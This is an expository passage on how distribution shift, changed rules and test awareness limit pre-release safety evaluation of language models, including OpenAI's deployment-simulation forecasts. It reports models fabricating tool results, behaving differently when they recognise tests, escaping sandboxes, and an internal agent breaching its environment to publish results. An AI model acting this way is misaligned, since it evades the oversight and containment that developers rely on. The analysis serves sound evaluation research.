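| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Included the whole revision |
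|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, told to prioritise the new evidence | 91.7% | 82.6% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritise the new evidence reduced the share of answers that kept outdated advice from 5.9% to 4.3%. Most incomplete answers had other faults, such as a missing condition or the wrong strength of recommendation. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically incorrect, though an incomplete answer can still be safe. The clinicians were slightly stricter than GPT-5, which graded the answers and had helped to build the benchmark.

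### New behaviour rules for the same request

The right response can also change when an AI developer revises its rules. OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major update in February 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four more by August 2026. In September 2025, for example, "safe completion" replaced the earlier style of refusal, and in October OpenAI added guidance on users who show signs of delusions or mania. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies OpenAI's announcements, lists another revision, in October 2026, which changed some default behaviours.

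Under the December 2025 rules, models should refuse violent immersive role play with users aged 13 to 17. An adult can send the same request in the same words, so the right response cannot be determined from the prompt without information about the user's age.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, graded several OpenAI models on 596 prompts against the Model Spec in force at the time. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. They expected some increase because the rules had changed since OpenAI trained the older models, but they also see real improvement. Grading each older model's answers against the rules in force when it was trained would separate the two effects. If GPT-4o had complied with those earlier rules in 78% of cases, for example, the revisions would account for 6 of the 17 points between it and GPT-5 Thinking. Guo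 and Wolfe also did not weight the prompts by how often users send similar ones, so the scores do not estimate compliance in actual use.

Some safety classifiers take the rules as part of their input, so developers can change the rules without retraining. In *BabelSafe* (2026), one such classifier did equally well on its original rules and on rules added later, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.97 on simple queries. A second stage of training had covered the added rules, so this result does not show that the classifier can apply rules it was not trained on. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) proposes measuring how often an LLM judge changes its verdict when the stated policy changes. It hypothesizes that safety training gives judges such strong priors about severe content that an unusual policy hardly affects their verdicts.

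### Detecting a fall in accuracy from new labels

If nobody tells the developer that the answers have changed, it needs fresh labels to find out. Suppose accuracy used to be p₀ and has fallen to p₁. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of random labelled cases needed to detect the fall with 80% probability is about

n = ( (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) )²

The two constants come from the normal distribution, which exceeds 1.645 standard deviations with probability 5% and 0.842 with probability 20%.

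| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 69 |
| 90% | 85% | 252 |
| 90% | 88% | 1,470 |
| 90% | 89% | 5,730 |

These numbers apply only if the developer knows the old accuracy exactly. If the developer has to estimate both accuracies from samples of equal size, detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 540 labels in each sample.

The developer can label far fewer questions if they know which topic to check. Suppose accuracy was 90% on every topic, then fell to 40% on questions about returns, which make up 10% of all questions. Overall accuracy is then 85%. To detect the drop, the developer could label about 250 random questions or six about returns. With the six, the developer would conclude that accuracy has fallen if the assistant got at least three wrong.

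Collecting labels also takes time. A company that receives 1,000 questions a day and labels ten of them needs 25 days to collect 250 labels. If accuracy has fallen by five percentage points, the system gives 1,250 additional wrong replies in that time. If the company repeats the test every month on new data, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 46%, so it needs a stricter threshold or a test designed for repeated checks.

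Experts may disagree about the right answer. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, the two clinicians initially disagreed about the clinical correctness of 14% of the answers. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% appears as a fall from 82% to 78%, and detecting it takes about 600 labels. Labellers who have not heard of the new rule are a bigger problem, because they mark the assistant's outdated replies as correct.

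Some monitoring methods are designed to need few labels. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses a safety classifier's internal state to estimate whether the classifier's verdicts follow the developer's policy. It monitors these estimates without labels and uses a limited number of labels for repairs. Its tests used simulated drift. A classifier's internal state depends on its input, so if only the policy changes and the classifier does not receive the new version, the estimates stay the same.

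### Newer models and older cases

Once developers have detected a change and collected target labels, they can restore the coverage of prediction sets by recalibrating. To restore accuracy, they have to retrain the model or supply the new information in the prompt.

A model trained after a change does not always give the new answer. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three assistants on an Indian law amended in 2018, years before their release. On ten cases involving the amendment and related developments, ChatGPT was right in 70%, Perplexity in 60% and Meta AI in 50%. On two groups of cases about established contract law, accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%. With only ten cases, the 95% interval for ChatGPT runs from 35% to 93%, so the difference may be due to chance. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger test of 512 medical questions whose answers had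 changed. Eight models scored higher when graded against the older answers.

A model that has fully adopted the new answer can still be wrong about the past. Prior and colleagues also asked 113 questions about events governed by an earlier version of a German law. Claude Opus 4.5 got the outcome right in 35% of cases from its own knowledge, 64% with web search and up to 81% with the date filter. ChatGPT-5.2 got 47% right with web search and 50% without it. Models with web search also did worse on events before late 2014 than on later ones, probably because search engines tend to return current versions of the law.

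## Forecasting a new model's behaviour from earlier user traffic

A company that replaces a language model usually has a large record of conversations with the old one. Before release, it can have the new model reply to users' messages from those conversations and count how often the replies break the rules. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI and compared the forecasts with the rates after release. They also measured how much a change in users' conversations altered a model's error rates, but they did not prove a guarantee.

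### Replaying old conversations

1. The developer draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Another model grades the reply for each kind of misbehaviour.
4. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast. After release, the same graders check replies from real use.

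Here the input x is the conversation so far, P is the distribution of conversations with the old model, and Q is the distribution with the new one. The forecast is an unweighted average over P, which is the same as importance weighting with every weight equal to 1.

Total variation distance gives no useful limit for such rare faults. If a fault occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies under P, a distance of 0.01 allows up to 1,010 of 100,000 under Q. A limit of B times the source rate would be much tighter, but nobody knows B for whole conversations.

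Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. They included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, the programming interface and the coding agent Codex. The results therefore provide little evidence about those uses.

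The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 categories. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine mostly concern deceptive or unhelpful conduct, such as inventing a tool's output. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

### Two rival forecasts

One rival forecast used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic, so Williams and colleagues fitted a curve for each category relating results on these prompts to the actual rates of three earlier releases. The other rival forecast used each rate from the previous release unchanged.

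Hard prompts were available for nine content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these 13, and the hard prompts in 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were in extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the prompts, so they could not be used to predict a direction. Without extremism, the simulation was correct in 9 of 10 comparisons and the hard prompts in 7. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was correct in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

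The forecast of no change was harder to beat. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the outcome. With K faulty replies among N, the score is

−( K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p) ) / N

and lower is better. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a one-sided test of whether it was better). The table shows six of the categories, in faulty replies per 100,000.

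| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast by simulation | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate of this behaviour would fall sharply, but it tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. The large gain on tool results and the large loss on fabricated facts almost cancelled out in the overall score. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

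OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error factor of 1.5 across all releases. The published rates for GPT-5.4 alone also give a median of about 1.5, but forecasting no change from GPT-5.2 gives nearly the same median, because many categories had similar rates in both models.

The simulation came closer than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed by less. This split favours the simulation in the first group, where a forecast of no change is by definition off by at least that factor. A developer also can't know before release which group a category belongs to. Still, large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model, and a forecast of no change always misses them.

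### Changes to the forecasts after release

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the new forecasts without knowing the outcomes, but OpenAI did not have these forecasts when it decided to release the model.

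They later found two errors in the rival forecasts. One was a copying mistake that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the forecast of no change look less accurate than it was.

| Version of the analysis | p-value against no change | p-value against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before the release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts after the update | 0.20 | 0.006 |
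| After correcting the errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

No version shows an advantage over the forecast of no change. Williams and colleagues made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the last result against hard prompts as confirmation either.

These details are easy to miss in shorter accounts. OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as registered in advance and compares them with the rivals only where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 12 of 13 and 7 of 13 results as percentages, but omits the tie with the no-change forecast and the 21-fold error.

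### Changed conversations and an imperfect copy of the product

A forecast can fail because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after release by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This gives three rates for each category:

- the rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations with GPT-5.2 in the simulation, which is the forecast,
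- the rate when it continues its own conversations in the simulation, and
- its rate in actual use.

The first two rates come from the same model, simulation and graders, so the probability of a faulty reply to any given conversation is the same for both. Only the mix of conversations differs. The ratio of the two rates is therefore the effect of covariate shift alone. This shift includes changes in what users ask and in which model wrote the earlier replies in a conversation.

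The last two rates are for the same population of conversations but in different surroundings, such as different software running the model or different results from its tools. The same recorded conversation can therefore have a different probability of a faulty reply in each, which is a concept shift.

Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, replaying the model's own conversations gives 20, and the actual rate is 16. The change in conversations made the forecast too low by a factor of 2, while the simulation made it too high by a factor of 1.25. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.6.

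For GPT-5.4, covariate shift made the forecasts wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category. The largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking, came from the simulation. Williams and colleagues suspect that these errors arose mainly because the software they used to generate replies differed from the software in the product. They have since removed that difference.

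The factor of 2.5 is encouraging, but it isn't a value for B. Some conversations may have become a hundred times as common without affecting any of the 20 categories, and a fault that depends on those conversations could become a hundred times as common too. The figure also comes from a single release, in which a model replaced a similar one.

Even without a new model, traffic changes from week to week. In the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next, although the largest changes occurred between models. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and concluded that using only the most recent ones might have been better. They caution that OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so not all of the variation came from users.

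### Imitating the tools

Reproducing the product is hardest when a model acts as an agent. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task. The files may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI employees. The model had access to what the tools had returned in the original task. It could also run commands on a copy of the code from that time, look up similar tool calls from other tasks, and read from network services without changing anything.

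To check the result, they showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all of it, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. This model acted as a domain classifier, and a better classifier might still find a difference.

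As a more direct check, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 and compared the rates of misbehaviour with the original rates. It describes them as just about within the error bars. The study also gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 on these tasks, but no rates from GPT-5.5's later use to compare them with.

### Older public conversations

OpenAI developed the method, ran the test and supplied the graders. No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026, and a full one would need OpenAI's private traffic. Outsiders can instead replay WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published.

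Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 continue 100,000 of these conversations each. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. With the same new model and graders, the older conversations gave worse forecasts, as one would expect from a larger covariate shift. Forecasts from WildChat still correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

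Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the comparison with two more models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They report that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the actual rate. WildChat would have revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the actual one, although the original chats came from models that didn't do this.

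Forecasts were worst for the six categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times those in the others. This is hard to reconcile with the average error factor of 3.6 they give for all misalignment categories, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. Larger errors in these six categories are plausible because two thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting.

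Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning, which the graders used to judge deception. Without the reasoning, the average error factor for misalignment rose from 3.6 to 4.0. Errors increased most in forecasts of concealed uncertainty, where they were about three times as large as with the reasoning.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would with real users. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified as tests 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard evaluations, depending on the type of evaluation, 5.4% of those from real use, and 5.1% of those from simulated conversations.

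The classifier mostly relied on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it misclassified as tests were from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

GPT-5.2 serves here as a domain classifier that distinguishes tests from real use, with a balanced error of at most about 3%. Suppose a developer wants to weight the results of a standard evaluation to match real use. Records that GPT-5.2 classifies as real use make up 94.6% of actual traffic but at most 1.1% of the evaluation. Those evaluation records would need an average weight of at least 86, and the second moment of all the weights would be at least 81. So 10,000 test cases would have an effective sample size of about 120 at best. If GPT-5.2 recognises every test case as a test, the evaluation has no records that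 could be weighted to represent that 94.6% of traffic.

The developer could calculate weights from the topic alone and ignore signs that a conversation is a test. This restores overlap, but covariate shift then holds only if the model behaves the same whether or not it detects those signs. There is reason to doubt this. In two groups of alignment evaluations, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how others might be overseeing it in 62% and 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. Graders also judged that such reasoning had affected its decisions more often in these evaluations than in simulated conversations.

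Simulated and real conversations may still differ in other ways, even though similar shares of both looked like tests. GPT-5.2 was checking for signs of a test, not for differences between the two. The simulated conversations also continued GPT-5.2's own earlier ones, whereas a new model would have to continue those of its predecessor. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply says that models start to mention tests when they encounter tool errors or unexpected events, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it. Such errors and events also occur in real use.

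### New tools, graders and rare failures

If a model gains a new tool, overlap fails, and we can't use conversations from before the tool existed to predict how the model will use it. Williams and colleagues therefore do not claim that the method works after a large change in what models can do. They also warn that new applications, world events and seasons can change the mix of conversations.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from the same summer. During limited use by employees, an internal model that can work on a task for very long periods misbehaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had missed. In one task, at a point where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour looking for a weakness in the barriers around its working environment, then used it to publish its results on a public website. The study's ChatGPT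 forecasts cover only the next reply, so they could not have measured a failure that takes an hour of work. Simulating several turns had not noticeably improved the forecasts in preliminary experiments, but those experiments used models that behaved differently.

The graders can also be wrong, and comparing rates before and after release does not reveal their mistakes if they make the same ones both times. To detect deception, they depend on the model's intent being explicit in its reasoning. If a later model hides its intent, the forecast and the measured rate could agree even though both are too low.

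A developer can calculate how common a new kind of misbehaviour could be without its search finding it. The team found no new kind in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. Assuming that their search would find any kind that occurred at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find, they could say with 95% confidence that none had a rate above about 3 in 100,000. The evidence for the first assumption is thin, because they could test the search on only one new kind, calculator hacking.

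OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting for the oversampling. This is importance weighting with weights that the developer knows exactly.

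Suppose 1% of conversations are risky and the developer draws half of the million from them. Each risky conversation then has a weight of 0.02, and each other conversation 1.98. If the failure occurs only in risky conversations, the developer can expect five cases instead of 0.1. The gain depends on knowing in advance where the failure occurs. If it also occurs in the other 99%, the developer has only about half as many chances to find it there.

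## What developers establish before release, set against the conditions

OpenAI's simulation started from real conversations and produced forecasts that the company could check after release. Most safety figures that developers publish with a new model come from tests whose inputs someone wrote or generated for the purpose. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that "it scored better on a set of evals someone built" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). For these figures, P is the distribution of test inputs, and Q is the distribution of cases after release.

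### Five measurements and what they describe

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document of test results, with each new model. The table draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. The last row covers OpenAI's simulation.

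| Measurement | Inputs | Result | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox escapes, Mythos 5.2 | More than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of them solvable only by escaping | Used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 3.1% | Test scenarios |
| Harmful requests, Opus 5.5 | Single messages and longer conversations on topics in Anthropic's usage policy | Slightly fewer harmless replies to single messages than Opus 5 | Test messages |
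| Malicious agent tasks, Opus 5.5 | Coding and computer-use tasks, without the product's additional safeguards | Refused least often of the models compared | Test tasks |
| Safeguards, Fable 5 | Sessions with the product | Triggered in under 5% on average | Use |
| Misbehaviour, GPT-5.4 | Old ChatGPT conversations | Forecast rates per 100,000 replies in 20 categories | Use |

Only the last row gives a forecast of how often a model will misbehave with users. The Fable 5 figure counts interventions by the safeguards, which also catch some harmless requests.

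If the 1,800 sandbox scenarios were independent, the 95% interval for Mythos 5.2's 3.1% escape rate would be about 2.4% to 4.0%. The test therefore doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is better than Opus 5.5, at 3.3%, but both are far below Mythos 5, at 39%. To estimate the escape rate in use, Anthropic would also have to know how often users' tasks put the model in a situation like those tested. If one task in 1,000 did, and the model behaved as it did in the test, it would escape in 31 of every million tasks.

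The second assumption is doubtful. According to Help Net Security, the model more often voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Suppose Mythos 5.2 recognised 80% of the scenarios as tests and never escaped in those. Its escape rate in the other 20% would then be 15.5%, which would be a better guide to its behaviour in use.

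The summary results for Opus 5.5 are mostly comparisons with earlier models. These comparisons require many prompts when failures are rare. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, the chance is 23%.

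The failure rate also depends on whether the developer counts prompts or replies. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for the much older Claude 2, which reports harmful output for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt. If one to five of the replies to each of those four prompts were harmful, the rate per reply was between 0.2% and 1.2%. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one measurement of harm that included exact numbers of both failures and cases.

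### Benchmark prompts and ordinary chats

Kaur also compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. Pairs of benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 when measured by their words and 0.19 when measured by embeddings. Pairs of one benchmark prompt and one real query averaged 0.057 and 0.055, about a third as high.

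The benchmarks therefore do not represent ordinary chats, but these averages don't give a density ratio. Two randomly chosen chat queries may also have little in common, because people chat about so many subjects. Kaur adds that the comparison does not measure the distance to malicious use. A benchmark of attacks could be far from ordinary chats but close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare it with.

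Suppose a benchmark matched real attacks perfectly, and a model gave no harmful reply to 520 independent prompts from it. The model's failure rate on real attacks would then be at most 0.57%, with 95% confidence. If attacks made up at most 1% of requests, they would cause at most 57 harmful replies per million requests. The developer needs evidence that the benchmark matches real attacks and that attacks make up at most 1% of requests, and has to measure harm in ordinary chats separately.

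In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model misbehave, often adapting each attempt to the model's last reply. Kaur counts a whole campaign of attempts as one trial. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure divides those odds by only 1.5. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, for Opus 5.5. How reassuring this is depends on how often the same search finds such a jailbreak when one exists. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models known to have a dangerous capability but almost never report how often their tests reveal it.

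### Ordinary chat and agents with new tools

The table compares two kinds of deployment with the conditions of the guarantees. A developer has past traffic for ordinary chat, but may have none for an agent with a new tool.

| Condition | Ordinary chat | Agents with new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio known or estimable | Partly: topics are easy to compare across months, but classifiers can separate full texts too well to give usable weights | No, until users have worked with the tool |
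| Overlap | Plausible between one month's chats and the next, doubtful between standard tests and use | Fails for tasks that involve the new tool |
| Unchanged correct responses | Fails where facts or behaviour rules have changed | Also depends on files, permissions and websites, which change between test and use |
| Enough labels from use | Possible after release, if the graders are accurate | Slower and more expensive, because one task can take hours |
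| Unchanged system | Often fails: developers change safeguards, settings and standing instructions | Often fails: customers also add their own tools and instructions |

Models' internal representations, as well as their replies, provide evidence against overlap between tests and use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour, but even these could bias an estimate that weights test cases by topic alone.

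For the last condition, *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two clinics that use the same model. One passes on the model's first answer to a question about a drug interaction, while the other makes it ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies first. No test of the model alone can distinguish the two systems. In the paper's experiment with three frontier models and 180 transcripts, instructions to help users check the answers raised one model's score to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. So a developer can't assume that added instructions will work on a new model as they did on the old one.

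When safeguards block a request to Fable 5, Anthropic has Claude Opus 4.8 answer it instead. Since this happens in under 5% of sessions, the share of sessions with a fault can differ by at most five percentage points from what it would be without the safeguards. This limit is useful for common errors but too loose for rare ones. The safeguards also change between versions. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released ten weeks earlier.

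For agents, even rankings may not carry over from one test to another. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, report on a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. For 20 entries in planning, the correlation between public and hidden test rankings was 0.69, but average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden test. For 13 entries that carried out tasks, the correlation was −0.13. The 95% interval (−0.64 to 0.45) is wide because there were so few entries, and Patel and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive.

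### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Even when P and Q are the same, a test can miss failures because it covers far fewer cases than the product will handle. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a small test to a large deployment. It measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces no harmful reply when tried once may still have an elicitation probability of 0.1%.

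As n grows, the highest probability among n queries rises, and its logarithm shrinks towards zero as a power of n. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is 10⁻², or 1%, for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹, or 10%, for 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit this relation to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

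The forecasting method was tested on requests, written by a language model, for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, all from 2024. The method used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

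Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They note that data from a trial with users can partly justify this, but not if use changes over time. An upper limit B on the density ratio would allow a weaker assumption. The share of queries with an elicitation probability above any given level would then be at most B times as large in deployment as in the test, so the developer could use the forecast for B · n queries in place of the forecast for n. In the example with B = 10, the forecast for 10,000 queries rises from 1% to 10%. This adjustment still requires each query to have the same elicitation probability in the product as in the test.

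In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used about 65,000 runs of a model to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs, ranging from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They searched for inputs likely to produce a given output and used importance weights to correct for the search. Their models had only one to four layers. The method also needs an exact formula for the input distribution, which is available for words drawn independently at random, but nobody has one for what users will type.

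### A million cases without a failure

Suppose a developer tests a model on one million independent cases and finds no serious failure. The 95% upper limit on the rate of serious failures is then about 3 in a million for the test distribution, by the same calculation as for the support assistant's mistaken refund promises. The limit in actual use depends on what the developer knows about the density ratio.

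| What the developer knows about use | Upper limit on failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| Same distribution as the test | 3 |
| No input is more than 10 times as common as in the test | 30 |
| Same distribution as the test, except for the 0.1% of cases that involve a tool missing from the test | 1,003 |
| Only that the second moment of the weights is at most 5.26, as in the support example | about 4,000 |
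| Nothing | 1,000,000 |

The figures in every row except the last hold only if a given input is as likely to cause a failure in use as in the test. The third row allows for a failure in every case that involves the new tool. In the last row, no figure follows from the test, because inputs that almost never occur in the test could make up nearly all the inputs in use. Kaur makes the same point about benchmarks without any harmful replies.

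These limits allow many failures in a large service. Jones and colleagues say deployed language models receive billions of queries a day. In one billion queries, a limit of 3 failures per million allows 3,000 failures, and a limit of 30 per million allows 30,000.

Developers often generate many test cases from the same templates, so the cases are not independent. If the million cases come in groups of 25 variants, with a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes in a group, a standard correction treats them as equivalent to about 294,000 independent cases. The first limit then rises from 3 to about 10 per million. Kaur cautions that the correction is approximate.

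A limit of 10 on the density ratio may be plausible for the topics of ordinary chats, but it is hard to defend for misuse, because attackers choose the inputs that work. If a jailbreak occurs in one in 10 million requests before someone posts it online and in one in 10,000 afterwards, its density ratio is 1,000.

### Safeguards, staged release and monitoring

Developers can reply that they do not rely on a guarantee carried over from tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues from a series of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that safeguards and monitoring would reduce the remaining risk. It states these claims in terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", and lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity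 evaluations* and *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describe how agents from Anthropic and OpenAI acted outside the limits of their tests and reached real systems during 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after such disclosures.

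A safeguard can prevent harm that nobody forecast, but developers also estimate its failure rate from tests. Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests and a separate classifier misses 1% of them. One harmful request in 10,000 gets through if the two fail independently, but one in 100 does if they fail on the same unusual wordings. An attacker who looks for such wordings can raise the rate further.

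Staged release can supply labelled cases from actual use before most people have access. If the developer gives a new model to a random 1% of users, their conversations are a fair sample of what all users would do with it at that time. A developer can instead limit access to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical work. This limits who can misuse the less restricted form, but these organisations are not a fair sample of all users, so experience with them is weak evidence about the general public.

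Monitoring supplies labels from Q itself, so the developer needs no density ratio. If graders check 100,000 randomly chosen replies from one month and find no failure, the failure rate for that month is at most 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. If the graders detect only half of all failures, the limit is 6 in 100,000. To find their detection rate, the developer has to test them on known failures, and these may be easier to spot than the ones that occur in use. The developer also learns the limit only after any harm that month has occurred, and it applies to the next month only if users and the system stay the same.
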